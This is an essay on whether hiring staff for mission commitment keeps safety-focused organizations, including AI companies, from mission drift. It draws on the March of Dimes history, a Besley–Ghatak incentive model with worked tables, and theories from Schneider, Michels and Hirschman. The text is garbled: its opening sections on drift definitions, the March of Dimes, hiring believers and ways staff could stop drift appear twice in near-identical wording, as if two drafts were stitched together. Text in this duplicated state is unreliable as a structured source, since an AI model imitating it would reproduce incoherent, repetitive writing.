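# Does Hiring for Mission Commitment Keep Safety-Focused Organizations on Their Mission?

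## What mission drift is and how staff could prevent it

Mission drift is a lasting shift in an organization's activities away from its founding purpose. Researchers who study charities and social enterprises (businesses that trade to try to solve a social problem) use the term most, but it applies to any organization that has a purpose besides making money. The worry is greatest for safety-focused organizations, which were founded to prevent harm to others, such as a public-health agency or an AI company whose founders thought the technology dangerous. These organizations need money, staff and political goodwill, and the people who supply these often want something other than safety.

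A founder who foresees this may decide to hire people who believe in the mission. Cold Takes' *What AI companies can do today to help*, an essay from a blog about the risks of advanced AI, argues for this approach. It reasons that an AI company may one day have to hold back a system that is both very profitable and very dangerous, and that its leaders would not want to face angry employees asking what their shares are worth. The essay therefore recommends that companies screen employees and investors for people likely to accept such decisions.

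That argument assumes that leaders want to do the right thing and need staff who will let them. Many founders also hope that staff who believe in the mission will hold the organization to it when leaders begin to drift from it. This is a much stronger hope and needs separate evidence, because hiring for mission commitment might change who joins, how hard they work and how long they stay without preventing drift.

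### What counts as drift

The standard example of mission drift comes from microfinance, the business of making small loans to poor people. Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize, complained in 2011 that several lenders were drifting toward profit. A lender can drift without anyone deciding to abandon the poor. *Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) describes how a lender raises the size of its loans, and the larger loans go to better-off clients.

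Grimes and his co-authors define drift as a gap that outsiders perceive between an organization's actions and its image, which is what outsiders take to be central and distinctive about it. One response to drift they list is "containing," in which an organization keeps the public from noticing or minding what it has done. This makes their definition awkward for safety, because an organization that contains well enough no longer counts as having drifted. Defining drift by conduct avoids this problem. An organization has then drifted if it has stopped doing what it was for, whether or not outsiders can tell.

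Their account of how drift happens is more useful. They separate coordinated change, which leaders design and oversee, from uncoordinated change, in which members respond to conflicting demands on their own. They cite a study by Plowman and colleagues of a church where small decisions amplified one another until the church had broken with its history. They also separate changes to an organization's core (whom it serves and what it offers them) from changes to its less central parts.

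They propose a U-shaped relationship between money and mission drift. Leaders with very little money depend on outside funders and bend to them, while leaders with a great deal to spare lose discipline and start ventures far from the original business. Organizations with roughly what they need stay closest to their core. They support this proposition with examples but do not test it. *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises* supports the first half, also naming heavy dependence on one provider of resources as a cause of drift. Meyer (2025), in *Breaking Good?*, reviewed three decades of research on nonprofits that adopted business practices and found that early warnings of drift had given way to a more mixed picture.

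Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh?*, replied that most organizations have several purposes, so one group may see drift where another sees the mission carried out. They add that an organization with several goals may need people who care about each of them, because each group stops the others from taking over. This is a reason not to hire only one kind of believer. They also object that Grimes and his co-authors do not clearly separate drift from strategic change, since earlier work treated drift as slow, unintended and visible mainly in hindsight. *From mission drift to practice drift* (2025) goes further and limits "practice drift" to change that people inside the organization do not intend, notice or want.

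Defining mission drift only as slow, unintended change is too narrow for the question of whether staff can keep an organization on its mission. Leaders sometimes knowingly give up a burdensome purpose, and a founder has as much reason to fear this as slow erosion. But if deliberate change can count as drift, the definition has to distinguish drift from a legitimate change of purpose.

### The March of Dimes

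The March of Dimes is the best-known case of an organization that finished its job. President Franklin Roosevelt created it in 1938, as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, to fight polio, and put his former law partner Basil O'Connor in charge. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) uses the organization's archives to reconstruct what happened next. When Jonas Salk began work on a vaccine with foundation funding in 1951, O'Connor saw that success would make the foundation obsolete. He recruited an administrator, Melvin Glasser, to be "in charge of worrying" about what came next.

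Glasser commissioned a Gallup poll of 2,000 Americans and the foundation's chapter leaders and volunteers. Glasser also had a Columbia University bureau interview 234 chapter leaders and 1,000 members of the public about why they supported the foundation and how loyal they were to it. After these surveys, Glasser wrote 28 criteria for a new program and compared candidates. The foundation's leaders rejected geriatrics and mental health, partly because they could see no clear line of research or no meaningful work for volunteers. In July 1958, after five years of planning, O'Connor announced a broader program at a press conference in New York. It covered arthritis, birth defects and viral diseases as well as polio, and the organization did not narrow it to birth defects until the mid-1960s.

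This was a change of purpose rather than drift, mainly because the old purpose had nearly been achieved. The United States had almost 58,000 polio cases in 1952 and fewer than 1,000 a year by 1962, according to TIME. The leaders were also open about the change and had reasons that volunteers could examine. Openness alone would not have been enough, because an organization that openly gives up unfinished work for work that pays better has still drifted.

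Part of this case does look like a founding commitment giving way to money. In 1958 O'Connor promised to keep paying for the care of polio patients. But donations had been falling since the vaccine succeeded, and by 1959 chapters in half the states were insolvent, with about $7 million owed to hospitals. He ended the aid in 1960, although people disabled by polio still needed care. It is hard to see how the foundation could have kept the commitment. Many chapters still thought of themselves as "the Polio Foundation." They resisted when headquarters merged them to cut costs, and more volunteers left than the leaders had expected.

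These volunteers' attachment to the original cause led them to oppose a broken promise and, as far as one can tell, a sensible new direction too. This matters to founders who want to hire believers, because people committed to a founding purpose can't always tell when it is complete.

### Hiring believers, and other ways to end up with them

Mission hiring means choosing staff partly for their commitment to the organization's purpose, as well as for skill. The organization does the choosing. A committed workforce can also come about with no such policy:

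- **Self-selection:** people who care about the purpose apply and accept, and others do not bother.
- **Socialization:** newcomers take on the organization's values through training and daily practice.
- **Attrition:** people who do not share the values leave.

Kjeldsen, who studied motivation among Danish public-service workers, treats these as separate processes. *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy, 2025) uses the same processes to explain why people in one occupation come to resemble each other. They can all operate in one firm. *Matching People and Organizations* (1991) tracked 171 new auditors at eight large American accounting firms and found that those whose values matched the firm's on arrival adjusted faster and liked the job more.

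If staff commitment comes mostly from self-selection, a founder may achieve as much with a plain public statement of purpose as with a values interview. If it comes mostly from socialization, screening is largely wasted and the founder should focus on training and on who runs it.

Staff can be committed to different things. Those with mission commitment care about the purpose itself and would be glad to see a rival organization prevent the harm better. Those committed to the organization want it to survive and do well. O'Connor expressed this second kind of commitment when he said that closing the foundation would be "a criminal disservice to the American people," given its experience and popularity. Others are loyal to a leader or to their immediate colleagues.

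In good times, commitment to an organization's purpose, to the organization itself, and to its leader look alike, because all three produce long hours and low turnover. They lead to different responses when a trusted director says the safety budget must shrink or the organization will go under. Someone committed to the purpose asks whether the organization is worth saving without its safety work. Someone committed to the organization finds the argument from survival almost unanswerable, and someone loyal to the director assumes there must be good reasons for the cut. Employees who own shares also have a financial interest in favoring revenue.

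It is hard to tell these people apart in interviews. *Talent value alignment and scaling the animal movement*, an essay by a specialist in training and organizational change, acknowledges that alignment is hard to measure directly and suggests partial signals such as sustained volunteering, relevant courses and personal giving. Those signals probably identify people who care about a cause, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the same people would oppose an employer they admire.

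### Four ways staff could stop drift

The most modest way staff can prevent drift is through everyday decisions, such as which applicants a loan officer sees or how thoroughly an inspector checks. Where drift is uncoordinated and builds up from small decisions, people who keep the purpose in mind can stop it without confronting anyone. Their choices matter much less once leaders have coordinated the change by moving the budget or closing the program. Staff also have to notice the drift. *Micro Foundations of Mission Drift* traces drift partly to growing psychological distance between staff and the purpose, which can happen to people who sincerely believed in it when they arrived.

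Voice, meaning objection from inside the organization, can influence decisions that everyday work cannot. The animal-movement essay argues that people who care deeply about a mission are more willing to challenge bad decisions. This is a practitioner's plausible judgment, but it covers only whether people speak up, and someone with power also has to listen. Grimes and his co-authors leave open what happens when employees detect drift before outsiders do, and mention whistle-blowing as one possibility. Whistle-blowing would bring the objection to people whom leaders cannot ignore as easily.

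Staff can also threaten to leave. The threat has force if they are hard to replace and leaders believe they will go. Mission hiring plausibly strengthens both conditions, since believers are scarce and may leave for reasons other than pay. But if they do leave, the organization loses the people who objected, a tension between exit and voice on which the economist Albert Hirschman built a theory. The March of Dimes lost its disappointed polio volunteers and continued on its new course.

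Decision rights are the formal power to settle a question, such as electing a leader or blocking a product release. In Baghdady and Maddock's history, for example, the national officials of the Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation agreed in the late 1950s to merge with O'Connor's organization, but their chapters blocked the merger by voting against it. Baghdady and Maddock call O'Connor autocratic, and his own chapters could only resist and then leave. I doubt that the arthritis volunteers cared more about their cause than the polio volunteers did, but they had a vote. Cold Takes points out that in an ordinary company, shareholders can replace the board and the board can replace the chief executive. Employees have no such power unless the founders give it to them.

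## What mission drift is and how staff could prevent it

Mission drift is a lasting shift in an organization's activities away from its founding purpose. Researchers who study charities and social enterprises (businesses that trade in order to solve a social problem) use the term most, but it applies to any organization with a purpose besides making money. Drift is most worrying in safety-focused organizations, which were founded to prevent harm to others. Examples include public-health agencies and AI companies whose founders thought the technology was dangerous. These organizations need money, staff and political goodwill, and the people who supply these often want something other than safety.

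A founder who expects mission drift may decide to hire people who believe in the mission. Cold Takes' *What AI companies can do today to help*, an essay from a blog about the risks of advanced AI, gives one reason to do so. An AI company may one day have to hold back a system that is both very profitable and very dangerous, and the essay warns against facing that decision with angry employees asking what their shares are worth. It therefore recommends screening both employees and investors for people likely to accept such decisions.

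That reasoning assumes that leaders want to do the right thing and need staff who will let them. Many founders also hope that committed staff will hold the organization to its mission when its leaders begin to stray from it. This much stronger hope needs separate evidence, because mission hiring might change who joins, how hard they work and how long they stay without preventing drift.

### What counts as drift

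Microfinance, the business of making small loans to poor people, is the standard example of mission drift. Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize, complained in 2011 that several lenders were drifting toward profit. A lender can drift without anyone deciding to abandon the poor. As Grimes, Williams and Zhao recount in *Anchors Aweigh* (2019), it raises the size of its loans, and larger loans go to better-off clients.

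Grimes and colleagues define drift as a gap that outsiders perceive between an organization's actions and its image, meaning what outsiders take to be central and distinctive about it. This is awkward for safety, because an organization could then end its drift by successfully keeping the public from noticing or minding what it has done, one of the responses they list, which they call "containing." Defining drift by conduct avoids this problem, because an organization that has stopped serving its purpose has then drifted whether or not outsiders can tell.

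Their account of how drift happens is more useful. They distinguish coordinated change, which leaders design and oversee, from uncoordinated change, in which members respond to conflicting demands on their own. They cite a study by Plowman and colleagues of a church where small decisions amplified one another until the church had broken with its history. They also distinguish changes to the core of an organization (whom it serves and what it offers them) from changes at the edges.

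They propose a U-shaped relationship between money and mission drift. Leaders with very little money depend on outside funders and give in to them, while leaders with a great deal to spare lose discipline and start ventures far from the original business. Organizations with roughly what they need stay closest to their original mission. They support this with examples but do not test it, though *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises* also names heavy dependence on one provider of resources as a cause. Meyer (2025), in *Breaking Good?*, reviewed three decades of research on nonprofits that adopted business practices and found that early work warned of drift but the later evidence was more mixed.

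Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh?*, replied that most organizations have several purposes at once, so one group may see drift where another sees the mission carried out. They add that an organization with several goals may need people who care about each of them, because each group stops the others from taking over. This is an argument against hiring only one kind of believer. They also object that Grimes and colleagues do not clearly separate drift from strategic change, since earlier work treated drift as slow, unintended and often visible only in hindsight. *From mission drift to practice drift* (2025) uses "practice drift" only for change that the people inside an organization do not intend, notice or want.

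That definition is too narrow for asking whether staff can keep an organization on its mission. Leaders sometimes knowingly give up a costly purpose, and a founder has as much reason to fear this as gradual drift. But if deliberate change can count as drift, the definition has to distinguish it from a legitimate change of purpose.

### The March of Dimes

President Franklin Roosevelt created the March of Dimes in 1938, as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, to fight polio, a mission it completed. He put his former law partner Basil O'Connor in charge. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) uses the organization's archives to reconstruct what followed. When Jonas Salk began work on a vaccine with the foundation's money in 1951, O'Connor saw that success would make the foundation obsolete. He recruited an administrator, Melvin Glasser, to be "in charge of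 worrying" about what came next.

Glasser commissioned Gallup to poll 2,000 Americans, along with the foundation's own chapter leaders and volunteers. He also had a Columbia University bureau interview 234 chapter leaders and 1,000 members of the public about why they supported the foundation and how loyal they were to it. He then wrote 28 criteria for a new program and compared candidates. The foundation's leaders passed over geriatrics because it offered no clear path for research, and mental health because they could not see what volunteers would do. In July 1958, after five years of planning, O'Connor announced a broader program that covered arthritis, birth defects and viral diseases as well as polio. The foundation did not narrow it to birth defects until the mid-1960s.

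This was a change of purpose and not drift mainly because the old purpose had nearly been achieved. The United States had almost 58,000 polio cases in 1952 and fewer than 1,000 by 1962, according to TIME. The leaders also said openly what they were doing and had reasons that a volunteer could examine. Openness alone would not have been enough, because an organization that announces it is giving up unfinished work because other work pays better has still drifted.

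In 1958 O'Connor promised to keep paying for the care of polio patients. But donations had been falling since the vaccine succeeded, and by 1959 chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million. He ended the aid in 1960, when people disabled by polio still needed care. Here the foundation does seem to have dropped a founding commitment under financial pressure, though it is hard to see how it could have kept that commitment. Many chapters still thought of themselves as "the Polio Foundation." They resisted when headquarters merged them to cut costs, and more volunteers left than the leaders had expected.

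These volunteers' attachment to the original cause led them to resist a broken promise and, as far as one can tell, a sensible new direction too. Founders who hire people for their commitment to the mission can't count on them to recognize when it is complete.

### Hiring believers, and other ways to end up with them

Mission hiring means choosing staff for their commitment to the organization's purpose as well as their skill. An organization can also end up with a committed workforce without such a policy. People who care about the purpose may apply while others don't (self-selection), newcomers may adopt the organization's values through training and daily practice (socialization), or people who don't share those values may leave (attrition).

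Kjeldsen, who studied motivation among Danish public-service workers, treats these processes as distinct. *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy, 2025) uses the same processes to explain why people in one occupation come to resemble each other. If staff are committed mainly because of self-selection, a plain public statement of purpose may achieve as much as a values interview. If they are committed mainly because of socialization, screening is largely wasted effort, and the founder should worry about training and who runs it.

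"Committed" can also mean several things. Mission commitment is caring about the purpose itself, and someone who has it would be glad to see a rival organization prevent the harm better. Organizational commitment is wanting the organization itself to survive and do well. O'Connor expressed it when he said that closing the foundation would be "a criminal disservice to the American people," given its experience and popularity. Other people are loyal to a leader or to their close colleagues.

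These kinds of commitment look alike in good times, because they all produce long hours and low turnover. Suppose a trusted director says the safety budget must shrink or the organization will go under. Someone committed to the purpose asks whether an organization without the safety work is worth saving. Someone committed to the organization finds the director's argument almost impossible to answer, and someone loyal to the director assumes there must be good reasons. Owning shares in the company also gives staff a reason to favor revenue.

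Interviewers have trouble telling these people apart. *Talent value alignment and scaling the animal movement*, written by a specialist in training and organizational change, acknowledges that alignment is hard to measure directly and suggests partial signals such as sustained volunteering, relevant courses and personal giving. Those signals probably identify people who care about a cause, but they are much weaker evidence that the same people would oppose an employer they admire.

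### Four ways staff could stop drift

The most modest way staff can prevent drift is through everyday decisions, such as which applicants a loan officer sees or how hard an inspector looks. When drift builds up from small, uncoordinated decisions, staff who keep the purpose in mind can stop it without confronting anyone. Their everyday choices matter much less once leaders have moved the budget or closed the program. Staff also have to notice the drift. *Micro Foundations of Mission Drift* links drift partly to a growing psychological distance between staff and the purpose, which can happen to people who sincerely believed in it when they arrived.

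Through voice, meaning objection from inside, staff can influence decisions that their everyday work cannot. *Talent value alignment and scaling the animal movement* argues that people who care deeply about a mission are often readier to challenge bad decisions. This practitioner's judgment is plausible, but it covers only whether people speak up, and someone with power also has to listen. Grimes and colleagues leave open what happens when employees detect drift before outsiders do, and mention whistle-blowing as one possibility.

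Staff can also threaten to leave. The threat has force if they are hard to replace and leaders believe they will go. But leaving removes the people who objected. The economist Albert Hirschman built a theory on this tension between leaving ("exit") and objecting ("voice"). The March of Dimes lost its disappointed polio volunteers and continued on its new course.

Decision rights are the formal power to settle a question, such as electing a leader or blocking a product release. Baghdady and Maddock's history contains an example. While O'Connor was planning his new program, the national officials of the Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation agreed to merge with his organization, but their chapters blocked the merger by voting to stay separate. O'Connor's own polio chapters resisted consolidation too, but were consolidated anyway under his leadership, and Baghdady and Maddock call him autocratic.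 There is no reason to think the arthritis volunteers cared more about their cause than the polio volunteers did, but they had a binding vote. In an ordinary company, as Cold Takes points out, shareholders can replace the board and the board can replace the chief executive. Employees have no such power unless the founders give it to them.

### How to tell whether an organization has drifted

To check for mission drift, it is better to compare an organization's conduct with a dated record of its founding purpose than with its current mission statement, because an organization can widen its account of itself until old and new activities both fit. Grimes and colleagues call this "abstracting," and they note that large oil and gas companies advertise alternative energy far out of proportion to its place in their business. Community Impact Hub, a Western Australian government site, advises organizations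 to check their programs, services and funding sources for anything that does not fit their mission.

Staff could track what the organization does, where its money goes, whom it serves and which of its commitments it keeps. None of these measures is foolproof. A lender's average loan, for example, may rise because its poor clients prospered and borrowed more. If a safety team triples while its company grows tenfold, whether that is drift depends on whether the danger grew with the company. Dated, specific promises are the easiest to check, such as the pledge of patient care that O'Connor made in 1958 and withdrew in 1960, but leaders who learn this may start making vaguer promises.

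Researchers often have data on weak substitutes for mission drift, such as whether the organization survived, how many people quit, or how hard staff worked. An organization may survive because it drifted, since a new purpose can bring in money that the old one did not. Turnover can be low because the dissenters left years ago. Staff can also work very hard on the wrong goals, especially if they still believe those goals are right.

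### Two ways the evidence can mislead

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging from the cases that remain while ignoring those that dropped out. If a researcher asks the staff of a twenty-year-old organization whether it has kept its mission, most of those who thought it hadn't will already have left. The March of Dimes was founded to fight polio, but its volunteers in 1970 would presumably have reported strong commitment to preventing birth defects. Likewise, a survey of long-lived groups that screened their members strictly will miss any group that screened just as strictly and collapsed.

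An organization's own history can also make its changes of mission look simpler than they were. The March of Dimes' account presents birth defects prevention as the new mission that O'Connor announced in 1958, and leaves out arthritis, which the organization took up and later handed over to others.

Reverse causation is the mistake of taking an effect for a cause. Many surveys have found that government employees have more public service motivation, a wish to help others and society through public work, than employees of private firms. But most of those surveys covered experienced staff at a single point in time, so government jobs may just as well have produced the motivation as attracted people who already had it.

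Kjeldsen and Jacobsen (2013), in *Public Service Motivation and Employment Sector*, surveyed the same Danish physiotherapy students before and after they started their first job. Their motivation beforehand did not predict whether they went to the public or the private sector. It dropped sharply once they started work, but less in the public sector. Researchers who surveyed only working physiotherapists could therefore have mistaken an effect of the job for a reason people chose it.

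Larger studies point the other way. Woo and Kim (2024), in *Public service motivation and public sector employment in Korea*, used three waves of a national panel and found self-selection the better explanation. *Where does the good shepherd go?*, which uses data on 13,673 German employees, reports evidence of selection into public jobs by civic virtue but none of socialization. One likely reason for the disagreement is that the Danish study held the profession fixed. People may choose caring work for its own sake and care little about who runs the clinic. On retention, Bednarczuk, in *Public Service Motivation and Attrition*, found that Americans with stronger public-service values in childhood were more likely to remain in public employment. That alone would make a long-serving workforce look more devoted than the group originally hired.

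These panels follow people, but the founder's question is about organizations, where causation can also run in reverse. Committed people join and stay at organizations that keep their promises and leave those that break them. A comparison at a single point in time would therefore find more committed staff at organizations that kept their promises, even if the staff had no influence on that. To show that the staff made a difference, a researcher has to know how committed they were before the pressure came and how the organization then responded.

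## What theory predicts about hiring believers

Most theories about committed staff began with questions other than whom to hire. Economists wanted to know why public servants work hard without bonuses, and sociologists wanted to know why radical parties turn cautious. Their answers are still relevant to a founder who wants to hire believers, and they differ most on what happens when leaders change course.

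### Why a believer works harder for less

Economists usually treat a job as a bargain between someone who wants work done and someone who would rather not do it. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak (2005) modeled a worker who cares about the result.

In their model, leaders hire a worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The chance of success equals the worker's effort, *e*, a number between 0 and 1. Effort lowers the worker's payoff by *e*²/2, so each extra bit lowers it by more than the last. The leaders cannot observe effort, so they cannot pay for it directly. They can pay a fixed wage, plus a bonus, *b*, if the project succeeds.

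Success is worth π to the leaders and the bonus plus θ to the worker, where θ is the worker's satisfaction from seeing this project succeed. θ is zero for someone who works only for money, small for someone who cares about a different mission in the same field (such as a teacher who prefers another curriculum), and large for someone who shares the leaders' mission.

The worker chooses the effort that makes *e*(*b* + θ) − *e*²/2 as large as possible, which is

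*e* = *b* + θ.

Caring about the project therefore raises effort as much as an equal bonus would. The leaders anticipate this and choose the bonus that maximizes their own return, (π − *b*)(*b* + θ). That bonus is (π − θ)/2, or zero if the worker values success more than the leaders do. When they pay a bonus, effort is (π + θ)/2.

Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the leaders. The units are arbitrary, but π and θ must sum to less than 1 so that effort stays a probability. The figures below leave out the fixed wage, which is the same for everyone.

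| Worker | θ | Bonus | Effort | Leaders' return | Worker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works only for money | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| Believes in a different mission | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.123 | 0.061 |
| Believes in this mission | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.203 | 0.101 |

The believer succeeds 50% more often than the worker who wants only money, for half the bonus. The leaders' return more than doubles, and the believer is better off too. Besley argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that mission-oriented organizations should put their resources into selecting people who share the mission, rather than into incentives later. The magazine's example was the Peace Corps, which puts applicants through nine to twelve months of essays, interviews, medical exams and reference checks.

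All this assumes that the worker has no very good offer elsewhere. If rivals are bidding, the leaders must match what the worker could get from them, and the formula changes. If the worker could get 0.125 elsewhere, above the fixed wage, the leaders have to pay the money-minded worker a bonus of 0.5 and the believer only 0.2. Both then work at 0.5, so belief lowers the bonus without raising effort. A company competing for scarce engineers is probably closer to this case, so believers there might work no harder than anyone else.

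Low pay also helps screen applicants in this case. A money-minded worker would turn down a job with the believer's bonus of 0.2, because taking it would leave them with 0.02 instead of 0.125. An organization that pays modestly therefore sorts its applicants before interviewing them, but it loses that sorting if it grows rich enough to match its rivals' pay.

### When leaders change the mission

Suppose the leaders change the organization's purpose, and the believer's θ falls from 0.3 to 0.1. If the bonus stays at 0.15, effort drops from 0.45 to 0.25, which is less than the 0.30 the leaders would get from someone who never cared about the mission. Besley and Ghatak warn of this in government, where politicians can impose new policies on staff who joined for the old ones. Raising the bonus to 0.25 would bring effort back up to 0.35, but the leaders' return would be 0.123, down from 0.203 before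 the change.

The leaders will accept that loss only if the new purpose is worth enough to them. Their return is the square of (π + θ)/2, so π has to rise by more than θ falls. Here the new purpose must be worth more than 0.8 to them, when the old one was worth 0.6. Leaders with money-minded staff would switch for any gain. This is the strongest argument in economic theory for the idea that believers hold an organization to its purpose. Believers need not object or organize, because their disappointment alone lowers the leaders' return from the change. Besley and Ghatak see the same effect as a drawback, since it can also protect bad habits. They write that matching can "entrench bureaucratic conservatism."

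But a large enough prize outweighs any fixed amount of disappointment. Leaders can also replace disappointed staff. If the new hires care about the new purpose as much as the old staff cared about the old one, the only remaining deterrent is the cost of replacing people.

The timing of a decision also matters, because staff can withhold effort only while there is work left to do. A team that has already built a product has little to withhold when its leaders decide how to use it. Besley and Ghatak consider leaders who choose the mission after hiring, with no contract to bind them. These leaders choose whatever suits them best, regardless of whom they hired. If a contract can fix the mission in advance, the leaders may do better to compromise, because a worker who likes the mission will put in effort that the leaders would otherwise have to pay for. In this model, a founder who wants to protect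 a purpose gets more from a binding commitment than from believers alone.

The model also fits safety poorly in that it assumes everyone wants the project to succeed, some more than others. A believer at a safety-focused organization may sometimes want a project stopped, which amounts to a negative θ. If θ is −0.1, the leaders have to pay a bonus of 0.35 to get an effort of 0.25, and their return is 0.063. They would get a higher return from someone who didn't care about the project. Leaders who expect to take risks therefore have a reason to stop hiring believers, at least for the projects that believers would oppose.

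### How organizations come to employ one kind of person

The organizational psychologist Benjamin Schneider reached a similar conclusion about resistance to change without assuming anything about pay. In 1987 he argued that the people in an organization make it what it is, and that a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition decides who those people are. Attraction is self-selection by applicants, and selection is the organization's choice among them. Over time the cycle narrows the range of people. Schneider thought this would eventually make the organization slow to adapt, because everyone in it would see a new situation in much the same way. March's 1991 simulation of learning in organizations also suggests that sameness has a drawback.

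That rigidity may appeal to a founder who fears drift, but the cycle reinforces whatever kind of person is already inside and doing the hiring, whether or not they share the founding purpose. Suppose a famous organization begins to attract people who want a prestigious job, and some of them join the hiring panels. They will tend to pick others like themselves, and the remaining believers will feel less at home. The same process then protects the new purpose as well as it protected the old one. New leaders could cause the same shift, since Schneider argues that founders and senior managers have a lasting influence on who joins and who stays.

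People can also be alike in ways that have nothing to do with the mission. A company may hire mostly graduates of the same four universities who enjoy the same arguments but disagree about the company's purpose. Founders who hire for "fit" should know whether they are selecting for agreement about the mission or for other similarities.

The evidence for the attraction step is mixed. *People Make the Place?*, an early test by Bretz, Ash and Dreher, gave people a choice between job offers from two organizations. Of the psychological needs measured, only the need for achievement differed between those who chose one organization and those who chose the other. This weakly supports the idea that people choose organizations that match them. It is only a partial test for mission hiring, because a need for achievement is not a belief in a cause, and two ordinary employers may not differ as much as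 a bank and the Peace Corps do. The German data on civic virtue described in the last section do show some sorting into public jobs.

### Strict entry, and leaders who drift anyway

The sociologists Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash proposed in 1966 that being strict about who can join protects an organization's purpose. They were writing about social movement organizations, such as campaigning groups and revolutionary parties. An older theory held that movements inevitably become bureaucratic and fall under the control of a few leaders. Zald and Ash thought that this was one possible outcome among many, and that a movement could also split, merge, disappear, turn more radical or become more democratic (Garner and Zald, 2012, *Now We Are Almost Fifty!*).

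They distinguished inclusive organizations, which ask little more of members than general support, from exclusive ones, which put newcomers through a trial period, expect discipline and take up much of their members' lives. They proposed that exclusive organizations are less open to pressure to change their goals. Their members have given up a lot to belong and have fewer outside ties, so changes in the public mood affect them less.

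Zald and Ash also expected exclusive organizations to split more often. Members who care a great deal about the goal also care about small departures from it. A split may preserve the purpose in one fragment, but that fragment may not keep the organization's name, building and money.

Their proposition needs some care when applied to a company, because strict entry insulates an organization from pressure that comes through its members but does little about pressure from customers, investors or a legislature. A revolutionary party can fund itself from members' dues, but a firm that raises billions from outside investors is still exposed to pressure from them, even if it interviews every applicant about values.

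Robert Michels, a sociologist who studied the European socialist parties before the First World War, gave a reason to doubt that committed members are enough. These parties had many committed members and democratic rules, yet in *Oligarchy* Michels found their leaders moving away from the members. At first leaders emerge spontaneously and serve without pay, but then the work becomes a profession. Deputies in parliament learn the details of taxation and foreign policy, which members with ordinary jobs have no time to master, and soon the party cannot replace them at short notice. In Michels's account, this can happen even if the members keep their beliefs.

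Leaders openly took advantage of being indispensable. When a member of the General Association of German Workers proposed a change to its rules in 1864, its president, Ferdinand Lassalle, threatened to resign, and the association expelled the member. At the Italian socialists' congress in Bologna in 1904, some deputies voted for a reformist resolution against the wishes of the members they represented. When they were called to account, they offered to give up their seats. The party's voters forgave them because they wanted to avoid the expense of new elections and feared losing the seats. Two years later, 24 of the party's 27 deputies resigned in a dispute with the members over the general strike, which the deputies had repudiated. All but three won re-election.

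The voters in the Bologna case were committed to a purpose, but also to a party whose seats they didn't want to lose. When the two commitments conflicted, they protected the party. Strict selection for devotion could make this worse if it selects for devotion to the organization as well as to the cause.

Michels overstated his finding when he called it a law and summed it up as "Who says organization, says oligarchy." He chose his own examples and tended to explain away those that didn't fit. When miners in the Ruhr struck in 1905 against their union leaders' wishes, he attributed the strike to a misunderstanding, because the leaders had been threatening one for months. The arthritis chapters that voted down their own officials' merger with the March of Dimes are a clear counterexample.

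He also attaches a condition, that leaders always defeat the members "if only they remain united." Elsewhere he says that leaders are in real danger mainly when a rival group of leaders is rising. If that is right, committed staff might matter little under a united leadership and a great deal under a divided one, because each side then needs supporters.

Zald and Ash argued that when leaders are more radical than members, the members' apathy and rule by a few keep the organization radical. By the same reasoning, committed founders with firm control could keep a safety-focused organization on its mission even if most of the staff were indifferent. A founder who accepts this argument would spend less time interviewing engineers and more time choosing a successor.

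### Who leaves first

Michels described party leaders who got their way by threatening to leave, while Hirschman considered what happens when ordinary members leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he argued that the people who care most about quality are the first to notice a decline and would be the most effective at complaining about it, but are also the first to leave if they have somewhere better to go. For example, when the parents who care most about schooling move their children out of a failing public school, the school loses the parents who would have pushed it to improve. Loyalty helps by keeping people in the organization long enough to complain.

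The staff a founder hired to resist mission drift might be the ones who leave when it begins. In the worked case from Besley and Ghatak, the believer has a payoff of 0.101 before the mission changes, and the money-minded worker has 0.045. After the change, with the bonus still at 0.15, the believer's payoff falls to 0.031 and the money-minded worker's stays at 0.045. Only the believer's payoff falls, because part of it came from the mission. If both could get 0.045 elsewhere, the believer leaves and the money-minded worker has no reason to.

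The leaders can keep the believer from leaving by raising the bonus to 0.25, which raises the believer's payoff to 0.061. The believer then stays and works for a purpose he or she did not join to serve. Low turnover after a change of mission may therefore mean only that the organization could afford to pay people enough to stay.

Hirschman also gave a reason why the most committed might stay. Someone who quits an organization that is endangering the public still lives with the danger, whereas someone who stops buying a bad car is rid of it. A committed member may therefore stay in the hope of moderating what the organization does, and staying can seem more important as things get worse. Hirschman had in mind American officials who disliked the Vietnam War and did not resign. He thought such dissenters could end up being tolerated while everyone expected their objections and nobody acted on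 them.

So commitment to the purpose can lead people to stay or to leave, probably depending on whether they still think they can change anything. People whose loyalty is to the organization are likely to stay regardless. An organization whose leaders have stopped listening would then lose the people who care about the purpose and keep those who care about the organization.

Whether these departures speed up drift depends on what the people who left were doing. If they were running the safety reviews, their leaving does the mission a lot of harm. If nobody was heeding their objections, it does little harm, and it may help if they explain publicly why they left.

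### What a values interview does when the applicants change

Besley and Ghatak assume that everyone can see who cares about what, but real employers have to find out, and they make mistakes. The following figures are hypothetical, but they show how much depends on who applies.

Suppose an interview passes 80% of committed applicants and 30% of uncommitted ones, and that the organization is obscure and pays badly, so 60% of its applicants are committed. Of every 100 applicants, 48 committed and 12 uncommitted people pass, so 80% of those hired are committed. Then the organization becomes rich and famous, and only 15% of its applicants are committed. The same interview now passes 12 committed people and about 25 uncommitted ones, so only 32% of those hired are committed.

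Suppose a firm has 500 people, 400 of them committed. If it doubles in size under the new conditions, it adds 160 committed people and 340 others. Its committed share falls from 80% to 56%, and to 44% if it doubles again, even though nobody has quit and nobody has lowered the standard. The believers lose their majority during the second doubling, which matters if staff vote on anything important.

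Schneider's cycle makes the decline steeper. Suppose that uncommitted interviewers can't tell committed candidates from uncommitted ones, or don't care, and pass 55% of both. In the second doubling, 44% of interviewers are uncommitted, and the committed share of new hires falls from 32% to about 23%.

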